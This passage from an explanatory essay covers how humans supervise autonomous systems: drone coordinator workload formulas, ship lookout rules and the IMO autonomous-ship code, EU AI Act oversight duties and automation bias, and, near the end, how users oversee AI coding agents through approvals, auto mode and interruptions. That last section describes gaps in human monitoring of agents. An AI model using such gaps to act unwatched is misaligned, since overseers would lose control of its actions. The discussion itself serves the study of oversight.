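The basic formula also assumes that the coordinator understands a drone's situation the moment it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) identified three delays that the formula leaves out. Operators need time to reorient when they switch from one drone to another. A drone may have to wait while they deal with others. It may also wait because they have lost awareness of its situation and have not noticed that it needs them.

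They counted reorientation as part of the interaction time and added the other two delays to it:

machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + time lost through poor awareness) + 1.

If reorientation takes 15 seconds, the interaction time in the earlier example rises from 30 to 45 seconds, and the number of drones falls from 21 to 14 in good weather and from five to three in bad weather. If the other two delays together add another 15 seconds, the number drops to 11 in good weather and stays at three in bad weather.

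Reorientation occupies the coordinator, so it clearly reduces the number of drones one person can serve. A drone waiting in the queue takes up none of the coordinator's time, so adding the wait to the interaction time makes the estimate deliberately cautious. The queueing model is a better way to find out how long the drones wait, provided its interaction time includes reorientation.

In a simulation of several independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67 percent. Loss of awareness was the largest cause. Even in a highly automated version, where the system acted unless the operator objected, the number fell by 36 percent. Those reductions would turn 21 drones into about seven or 13, but the percentages depend on the simulated task and may not apply to parcel delivery.

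An alert can shorten the delay caused by poor awareness. But as with a takeover request in a car, the coordinator still has to work out the drone's situation, and the drone cannot send an alert about a problem it has not detected.

### Too busy and not busy enough

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves but needed new instructions when urgent targets appeared. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines markedly once utilisation passes 70 percent.

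By that standard, a coordinator in the queueing example could handle 15 drones in good weather and four in bad. The threshold is a useful warning, but it comes from one kind of task. Utilisation also counts only the time spent on tasks that researchers can observe, so a coordinator studying the map to predict a storm's path may look idle.

Performance may decline gradually rather than hold steady up to 70 percent and then collapse. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment in which 74 people supervised a mixed group of vehicles. Busier operators took longer to attend to a vehicle that needed them. This delay can make overload worse, because it lengthens the queue when requests are most frequent. The researchers' computer model made more accurate predictions when it included this effect.

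A coordinator supervising a reliable fleet has little to do and can become distracted. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, with a task only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half of the time.

Some participants performed well even though they were often distracted. The best participant paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only one percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He regularly switched his attention between the vehicles and other things, which kept him aware enough to help when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. This is some of the better evidence for an awareness duty, since it suggests that people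 can look away for stretches and still do the job. However, the success of a few people does not show that a company could teach everyone to do the same.

The main weakness of the fan-out formula is also clear when drones are very reliable. If each drone needs 30 seconds of help once every four hours, the formula allows 481 drones per person. A single coordinator with 100 drones would be busy about 21 percent of the time and would get a request every two and a half minutes on average. But if a sudden storm made every drone need help at once, a coordinator who gave each of them 30 seconds would take 50 minutes to help them all, which is longer than many delivery drones can stay in the air.

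A coordinator could respond faster by giving instructions to groups of drones instead of individual ones. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams et al., 2023) studied a commander who directed about 100 flying and ground robots in US military exercises at urban training sites. The commander completed the missions, though estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. A coordinator could similarly order every drone in a district to land with one command, which would take seconds instead of 50 minutes. That works only if each drone can find a safe landing place by itself. The commander also expected trouble during a demanding exercise, whereas a coordinator may receive the storm warning after six uneventful hours of parcel deliveries.

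## Ships, lookouts and remote operations centres

Every ship at sea must keep a lookout at all times, whereas the person supervising a delivery drone may never need to look at the sky. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations of 1972 requires a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that allows a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not specify how many people this takes. Under the STCW Convention, a separate treaty on the training and watchkeeping of seafarers, the number depends on the conditions.

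### When one officer may watch alone

Under the code that accompanies STCW, the officer in charge of the watch may be the only lookout in daylight, provided that three conditions hold each time:

- Someone has carefully assessed the situation and established beyond doubt that it is safe.
- The assessment takes full account of the weather, visibility, traffic, nearby dangers and any shipping lanes that need extra attention.
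- Help can come to the bridge immediately if the situation changes.

Nobody may leave the bridge unattended, and after dark a second person must keep the lookout. On most ships, that person may not steer at the same time. When deciding how many people to put on watch, the master must also consider the state of the bridge instruments, the crew's fitness for duty and any unusual work the ship is doing.

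This is load-based staffing that an inspector can partly check from the ship's log, which records when it got dark and who was on watch. Like the plan for one pilot during an airliner's cruise, the rule lets one person handle the quiet hours and call for nearby help when the work grows. But an officer whose attention has lapsed may not notice that help is needed.

The *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, reviewed 66 accidents from 1994 to 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and two thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout. The study found that crews often ignored the requirement for a second person on the bridge at night, probably because small crews had other work to do or needed the sleep. Because it looked only at accidents, it cannot show how much a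 lone watch raises the risk.

### The bridge alarm

The international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, also requires most ships to have an alarm that checks whether the officer is responsive. The officer has to reset it at regular intervals, which the ship can set to between three and 12 minutes. With the longest interval, an officer who collapses just after a reset sets off the following sequence:

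| Time since the last reset | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 30 seconds | An alarm sounds for the master or a backup officer |
| 14 minutes | An alarm sounds for other crew members |

At 15 knots, the ship travels just over three nautical miles before anyone outside the bridge hears an alarm. That is harmless in mid-ocean but may be too far near a coast.

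The cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed in western Scotland in February 2015. British investigators found that the officer on watch had been drinking and was alone on the bridge at night, with the bridge alarm switched off. A separate radar alarm sounded every six minutes, but he could reset it without leaving his chair. A bridge alarm can wake an officer or summon a colleague, but a reset shows only that someone pressed a button. The availability check in a level 3 car has the same limit.

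### What the new code asks of people

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but is not mandatory. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The code also covers individual automated functions, so a fully crewed ship can come under it if software does the navigating.

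The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) lets people run a ship from a remote operations centre on land. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may be in the centre only if nobody is on board, so a ship carrying two mechanics must also carry its master.

Everyone who manages the ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to do three things:

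- understand and interpret what the system reports
- supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate"
- intervene or override the system if required

The second item leaves the most room for interpretation. A company could have an operator check every change of course, which would be close to constant monitoring, or only those that the software flags, which is an awareness duty. The code does not specify which is required.

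The code requires that operators "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. Nobody could guarantee this if it were taken literally, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about operators who have lost touch with a process. A later provision makes the requirement more realistic, because it provides that the operator should have ample time and enough information to establish situational awareness before taking control. The code defines situational awareness much as Endsley does.

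"Ample" has no numerical definition. Regulation 157 gives a car's driver at least ten seconds to take over in most cases, while a ship's operator in open water may have many minutes. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each close a gap of six nautical miles in nine minutes. If the software alerts the operator at that distance, the operator has time to study the traffic before turning. If the software first detects a small boat one nautical mile ahead, a ship at 20 knots reaches it in three minutes, and a large ship needs part of that time to respond to the rudder.

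If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a fallback state, similar to a car's minimal risk condition. Stopping at sea is not always safe, because wind and current can carry a drifting ship onto rocks. The code therefore allows for several fallback states and calls for an anchor that works remotely or automatically. A ship should also be able to enter a fallback state when it loses its connection to the centre.

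### The watch ashore

The code allows remote operators to keep watch from the centre, and to share the watch with crew on board if the lines of responsibility are clear. That condition fits the experiments on shared monitoring, in which people checked less when only the pair's joint result counted. The code also calls for watchkeeping duties designed to maintain "operational attentiveness", but it gives no limit on time without a task and no way to measure attentiveness. Its chapters on alerts and watchkeeping do not mention an equivalent of the bridge alarm for remote operators who fall asleep.

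Each ship needs a document that sets its minimum crew. Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) notes that this document should state whether a crew member or a remote operator fills each role. There must be enough people for normal operation, equipment failures, fallback states and emergencies. This is a form of load-based staffing. Like the American draft rule for drones, it makes the company plan for more than routine operation.

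A centre that runs several ships should have one such document for each ship. The same operator could then be counted in two documents, on the assumption that the two ships won't be busy at once. To prevent this, the centre also needs a master plan that covers all its watches and is approved by every maritime authority that issued one of the documents. Each document comes from the authority of the country whose flag the ship flies. If the ships fly five different flags, five authorities have to accept the same plan, and the strictest may effectively decide how many operators the centre needs.

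The code leaves many of the details to these administrations.

| Subject | What the code sets | What the administration decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' qualifications | At least the STCW level, plus training in remote operation | Whether work in a centre counts as sea service when a certificate is renewed |
| Watchkeeping ashore | An "appropriate and effective" watch | Whether STCW's watchkeeping standards apply |
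| Number of operators | Enough for normal operation and emergencies | The number for each ship |
| Level of safety | What people expect of a conventional ship | The criteria and tests for showing it |

The first row is stricter than the American draft for drones, under which coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate. The second row is weaker than it looks beside the first, because an operator could hold a full officer's certificate and still not be subject to the conditions for watching alone. IMO has left labour and social questions about remote operators to the International Labour Organization, according to a 2025 proposal by Britain and other sponsors in a Council of the EU document.

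### One operator and several ships

IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator or per master. For example, it suggests that if a centre approved to control one ship adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed. Companies must also submit a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines, detailed enough for the administration to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

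The code's rules on alerts help an operator who oversees several ships. Each situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, so that a failed generator does not set off a dozen alerts. A workstation showing several ships should sort the alerts by ship, and the operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which gives priority to the kind of event most likely to overwhelm a centre.

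MUNIN, a European research project from 2012 to 2015, planned for one operator to oversee about six ships. The fan-out estimate used for drones would probably allow more, because a ship in open water can go for hours without help. But that estimate assumes the operator can attend to the ships in turn. A ship in difficult traffic may need the operator's undivided attention for 20 minutes, and a second ship that needs help cannot wait that long.

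The chance of such a clash is easy to estimate. Let u be the share of time for which each ship needs undivided attention, and n the number of ships. If the ships' needs are independent, no ship needs attention for a share (1 − u)ⁿ of the time, and exactly one does for a share nu(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. At least two ships therefore need the operator at once for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ − nu(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹.

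Suppose each ship needs 40 minutes of undivided attention a day in open water (u = 2.8 percent) and 15 minutes an hour in a busy strait (u = 25 percent). These figures are assumptions, not measurements.

| Ships per operator | Two or more need attention at once, open water | Two or more need attention at once, busy strait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% of the time | 6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 47% |

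With six ships in open water, the clashes add up to about 15 minutes a day, which a colleague at the next desk could cover. In a busy strait, an operator with six ships could not cope for nearly half the time. A company could avoid most of that by giving each operator ships in different waters or staggering their arrivals. Fog and satellite failures are harder to plan around because they can affect several ships at once, and in those cases the formula underestimates the clashes.

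A limit on the number of ships per operator therefore makes little sense unless it changes with the traffic, as the size of the watch on a conventional bridge does. Under the code, a ship's approved limits may include traffic density, and the guidance gives the example of a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. An administration could use the same measure to set the number of ships per operator, and require the centre to hand a ship to a dedicated operator before the ship enters a busy strait.

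A master is harder to share between ships. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, but the code does not prevent the same master from being responsible for several ships. In an emergency, the master and dedicated operators should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over, so a master responsible for two ships in the same storm might have to take control of both at once.

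### Whether sensors can keep a lookout

Autonomous ships must comply with the collision regulations, and the code gives them no privileges over conventional ships. The draft American rules for drones are less favourable to existing traffic, since some crewed aircraft would have to give way to drones. But the code leaves open how a ship with nobody on board can keep a lookout by sight and hearing.

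A supporter of autonomous ships can point out that Rule 5 places the duty on the vessel and does not mention human eyes. An operator watching live camera images is arguably keeping a lookout by sight, even from another continent. The law already accepts some equipment in place of the senses, since ships with fully enclosed bridges must carry microphones so the officer can hear fog signals. Infrared cameras can detect a boat in the dark that a human lookout would miss, and their performance does not decline after half an hour.

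The case is weaker for an operator who looks at the images only after an alert. Until then, no person is keeping a lookout, so the software has to be. IMO comes close to accepting this when it says that the navigation system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The system then keeps the constant watch, and the operator has a duty to be ready to respond.

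Safety then depends on what the software can detect. A small wooden boat may carry no transmitter and reflect little radar, and a person in the water is even harder to find. A sailor on the bridge might notice someone waving or a flare on the horizon without having been told to look for either, but an operator ashore will learn of them only if the software flags them. The master of an autonomous ship still has a duty to help people in distress, so a poor lookout can lead to deaths even when there is no collision.

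STCW requires the officer on watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. According to MarineLink, participants in an earlier IMO discussion concluded that STCW does not apply to masters and operators ashore. The new code instead allows an administration to treat a remote centre as directly associated with the bridge. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. It also insisted that the provision should not change existing mandatory requirements for the watch on the bridge. The working group kept the text.

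If an administration treats the centre as part of the bridge, the conditions for a sole lookout should apply there too. Each ship would then need a second person on lookout at night, which would rule out giving six ships to one operator. The administration could reasonably argue that darkness matters less with infrared cameras, and that fog, rain or a dirty lens would be a better reason to add a person. But it would need evidence of how well people and cameras detect small objects in those conditions. If the administration decides that STCW does not apply, it still has to explain who or what keeps the lookout when the operator is attending to another ship.

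The objection to an unattended lookout is strongest in coastal waters full of small boats. In mid-ocean, an operator who responds within a few minutes may well be safer than a tired officer who has been alone on the bridge since midnight.

### What the trial phase could measure

IMO plans to learn from a trial period it calls the experience-building phase. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the phase is meant to collect and analyse data on the use of the code and use that evidence to find where the code needs changes. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship-classification company, says the phase will collect operational data and also address data formats and access.

 

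IMO has not decided what ships must report. The working group ran out of time in May, so the committee invited proposals for its December 2026 session, where a new group is due to draw up the framework and a reporting template. According to IMO, members wanted standardised reports and attention to the skills that masters and remote operators need. Some warned against overburdening companies and developing countries. Japan told the committee about trials with four vessels and two remote centres.

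Accident rates are not enough to answer the question about lookouts, because few crewless ships are in service and collisions are rare. The ships' records are more useful. Under the code, they should be detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions. They could show how long operators took to respond to an alert and whether they chose the right action. But a log of what the software detected does not include the boats it missed.

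Ships that still carry a crew could help to fill that gap. A human lookout and the software would each list the vessels they detected, without seeing the other's list. If the lookout found a vessels, the software found b, and m were on both lists, the total number present is roughly

a × b / m.

Suppose the lookout lists 80 vessels and the software lists 90, with 75 on both lists. The two lists together contain 95 different vessels, and the estimated total is 96, so about one vessel is probably missing from both. The software also missed five that the lookout saw. The estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated, but a dark boat in heavy rain is hard for both to detect, so the number missed by both is likely to be higher. Trials with small boats at known positions would give a more reliable figure.

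The timetable may leave little room for such work. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036. The working group kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date. According to DNV, IMO does not have to complete the trial phase before it adopts the code, so governments could make the rules binding before they know how often the software fails to detect small boats.

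## The EU AI Act and people who oversee AI decisions and agents

Remote operators of ships and taxis supervise machines that can hit something. Under the European Union's AI Act, many overseers will instead supervise decisions about people, such as which applicants a company should interview, whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent, or whether a face on a recording belongs to a wanted person. This software usually does harm only when an official or employer acts on its output, so a person has time to check the output first. The danger is that the person agrees with the software without really checking.

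The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its oversight duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first group is AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. The second is AI systems with listed sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, biometrics, law enforcement and border control. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

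### What an overseer must be able to do

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

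The overseers must then be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
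- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The second item is an unusual awareness duty because it concerns what overseers know about themselves, namely that they tend to trust computers. The drivers and operators in earlier cases had to know what their machine was doing, which the first item covers here. People can know they have this tendency and still trust a computer that is wrong.

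Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat the reference to automation bias as a duty to notify and add a paragraph about it to the manual. They think this would fall short because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to find out whether their measures work.

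They also warn that the Act gives providers a reason to make overseers too sceptical, because it names only the tendency to trust AI too much. An official who overrules a correct result can also harm someone, for example by stopping the benefits of a person the software had rightly cleared of fraud.

### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

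Authority matters in this list because a junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software will probably do so less often, even after good training.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
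|---|---|
| New system for a listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date |

"Older" means on the market or in service before the relevant date in the first two rows. Under the last row, a company that buys recruitment software in 2027 and never significantly changes the software's design may never have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26, though other laws still apply.

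Until then, a more general duty covers staff who work with AI. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that these staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since the July 2026 amendments, they only have to take measures to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Six hundred cases a day

The Act does not set a number of overseers, a limit on their workload or a minimum time per decision. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

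Suppose software assesses 600 benefit claims a day and two officials split the work of approving every result. If each works seven hours without a pause, they have 84 seconds per claim. If both had to check every claim, each would have 42 seconds, unless the office hired more people. Even officials who are competent, trained and authorised to overrule the software could hardly read a disputed medical report in that time.

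A court might find that such oversight is ineffective, or that the officials lack the "necessary support", but the office would not know in advance how many seconds are enough. Laux and Ruschemeier note that workload, which the deployer controls, can contribute to automation bias, while Article 14 places the duty concerning that bias on the provider. They argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would make deployers responsible for the causes they control.

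Providers could state a maximum number of cases per hour in their instructions, which deployers have to follow. But providers have little commercial reason to do so, since a product that needs more staff is harder to sell. A low limit might also conflict with the deployer's freedom to organise its resources.

Choosing one limit for every use is hard. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that its effect on automation bias depends on the task. A minute may be plenty for checking a date of birth but far too short for comparing two blurred faces.

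Under the amended Act, the Commission is due to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but such guidelines do not bind the courts, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge. A European standard on human oversight is also in draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists 7 October 2026 as the end of its public enquiry. The standard would be most useful if it told deployers how to test whether their overseers have enough time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers it a challenge even to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

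### Telling people about automation bias

The training in the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues helped only against wrong instructions. A warning may therefore help an official question a fraud alert but do little when the software misses a case it should have flagged.

People may check an automated system more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told that it can. In 2008, the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while others had only been told that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and did not show how long the effect lasts. An overseer who then sees hundreds of correct results may well start checking less again.

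The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The experiment did not test warnings, but it suggests that an on-screen warning will achieve little if people have to write a report to disagree with the AI but can agree with one click.

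A design can instead make people think before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs, including one that showed people the AI's suggestion only after they had made their own decision. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a provider who chooses an interface by customer satisfaction may choose one that does less to prevent this reliance.

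It is unclear how large a problem automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three others that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. This suggests that doctors and judges may be less prone to the bias, but the tasks differed as well as the people. An official with only 84 seconds per case may also behave more like the online workers than other professionals would.

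To measure automation bias in a real office, an inspector needs to compare how often overseers decide wrongly when the software is wrong with how often they decide the same cases wrongly without any software. The difference between these error rates is the harm done by relying on the software. It was 19 percentage points in the circuit-board experiment.

This requires cases whose correct answers are known. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely proves bias, and that for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. There may be no correct answer to which of two good applicants deserves an interview, as there is to whether a circuit board has a crack. For decisions without a known answer, they expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, including records of how quickly each overseer decided. An approval after three seconds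 is good evidence that the overseer did not read the file, but an overseer who took three minutes may not have read it either.

### Two people for one face match

The Act comes closest to setting a staffing number in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

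The rule has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. It does not apply to these systems if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption is not automatic, but each country can pass a law that grants it. Even then, Article 26 prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the basis of a match found in recorded material, so someone still has to check the match, though one person may be enough.

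Research on face matching moderately supports the rule. In four experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Dowsett and Burton asked people whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person. Pairs of viewers were consistently more accurate than individuals, mostly because they did as well as their better member. But the partners worked together, whereas the Act requires separate checks, so a weaker reviewer cannot learn from a stronger one.

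A 2018 study led by Phillips, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is closer to separate checking. Its 57 professional facial examiners had three months to study 20 difficult pairs of photographs and could use their usual tools. They rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The median examiner scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Averaging the ratings of several examiners who had worked alone improved accuracy. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

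In the study behind that last result, the examiner and the algorithm judged the photographs independently. Under Article 14(5), both reviewers already know that the software has found a match, so all three judgements may share the same error. The result therefore does not mean that one person approving an algorithm's match is better than two people.

Software also makes the job harder by searching a large database for the most similar faces. In 2015, White and colleagues tested people on such lists of candidates, and they made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. Choosing competent reviewers may therefore matter as much as having two of them.

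To illustrate what the second reviewer could add, suppose the software proposes 100 matches, 60 right and 40 wrong. Each reviewer accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones, and a match counts only if every reviewer accepts it. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' errors, as in the earlier calculation for two watchers in a test car.

| Reviewers | Right matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Share of accepted matches that are wrong |
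|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Two, unrelated errors | 48.6 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Two, correlated errors | 51.3 | 4.8 | 9% |

The second reviewer protects innocent people in both cases but causes some correct matches to be missed. The police might reasonably object to this when looking for a kidnapped child, which is one argument for the exception. The benefit also shrinks if each reviewer relies on the other, as people did in the experiments on shared monitoring.

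The Act does not define "separately", which would ideally mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction says that the two people may belong to the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the logs to record both checks. A deployer could probably comply by having an operator accept the match and a colleague click to confirm it a minute later. It would learn more about its reviewers by planting known wrong matches among the real ones.

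### Green's objection and Laux's institutional checks

Ben Green raised a more basic objection in 2022, after examining 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. He also argued that this ineffective oversight makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When the software then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the result.

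The operator in the Tempe crash was in a similar position, since investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. The public may also be too easily reassured. In Naomi Aoki's experiments in Japan, people trusted AI in public services more when they learned humans would remain involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether oversight might create unwarranted trust instead of reducing the risks.

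Green would require institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then have to make this justification available for public review and get democratic approval before adopting the system. For example, an agency could not cite its officials as a safeguard unless it showed that they catch false fraud alerts.

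European data-protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a token human. The AI Act does not create this incentive, because human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so human oversight is not the only protection.

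Green's objection still applies to whatever risk remains after those requirements. Article 14 assigns that risk largely to the overseers, and it does not require deployers to publish evidence that they succeed. But a person who catches only some errors may still prevent harm, so removing imperfect overseers would be a mistake if the organisation used the same software anyway. Green's argument is strongest as a reason not to treat the presence of overseers as proof of safety.

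Johann Laux wants institutions to plan for overseers' fallibility, much as democracies limit officials' power even without a particular reason to distrust them. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review and correct it afterwards. He proposes six principles for both: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

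In a benefits office, these could mean that officials give reasons for their decisions and serve as overseers for a fixed period. A small group would decide difficult cases, and separate departments would run the software and judge its quality. Claimants could challenge the outcome in court, and the office would publish how often its overseers changed a result.

The research on attention suggests some adjustments. Periodical mandates might interrupt the growth of misplaced trust, but they also remove people who have learned where the software goes wrong. People tend to make less effort in collective decisions unless each member records a judgement first. If officials have to give reasons only when they disagree with the software, agreeing is easier, so the office should also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

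Second-degree review is probably the most valuable addition, because it can reveal patterns that no individual case shows. An auditor who sees that an official approved 2,000 results in a row can examine 50 of them carefully. The audit comes too late for some of the people affected, and it works only if the auditor has more time per case than the official had. An office that cut first-degree oversight to pay for audits would only shift the shortage of time from one level of review to the other.

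### From approving each step to interrupting

The same questions arise with software agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing, running and correcting a computer program. Many fall outside Article 14 because ordinary programming is not a listed high-risk use, but an agent that sorts job applications would fall under it. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting the work among them.

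Coding agents provide some of the first large-scale data on how people supervise such systems. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

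A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might refuse those five and 25 others that are harmless but unwanted. A careless user who refuses 30 at random would stop, on average, 3 percent of the harmful ones. Both users approve 97 percent of all requests. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which requests were harmful.

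Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which the agent can act without asking each time, the default on several of its plans. The company says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may well be true, but manual review is a weak standard when the reviewer approves nearly everything, and the company benefits when customers use its agent for longer. The figure also comes from a product that asked about many routine steps, and a user who saw one request a day might read it properly.

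Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and its programming interface, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports. New users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. A summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki gives the following changes with experience:

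| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the agent's work between one user instruction and the next. The two changes are compatible, because a user who approves every step can refuse one without interrupting, but a user who has given up approvals has to interrupt to stop the agent. Experienced users seem to have replaced checking every action with something like an awareness duty.

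The interruption rate does not measure how well users oversee the agent, because it leaves out the times a user should have stepped in but failed to notice. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Another possible reason is that people who never learned to work with the agent gave up before they reached several hundred sessions, so the change in the table may be due to dropout as much as to learning.

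Most of this work also involves little waiting. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a user to keep watching. People left the agent alone for long only in extreme cases. The longest one in 1,000 turns grew from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The median held steady, so the average user's experience is a poor guide to that of users who start a task and leave it running.

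### One person and many agents

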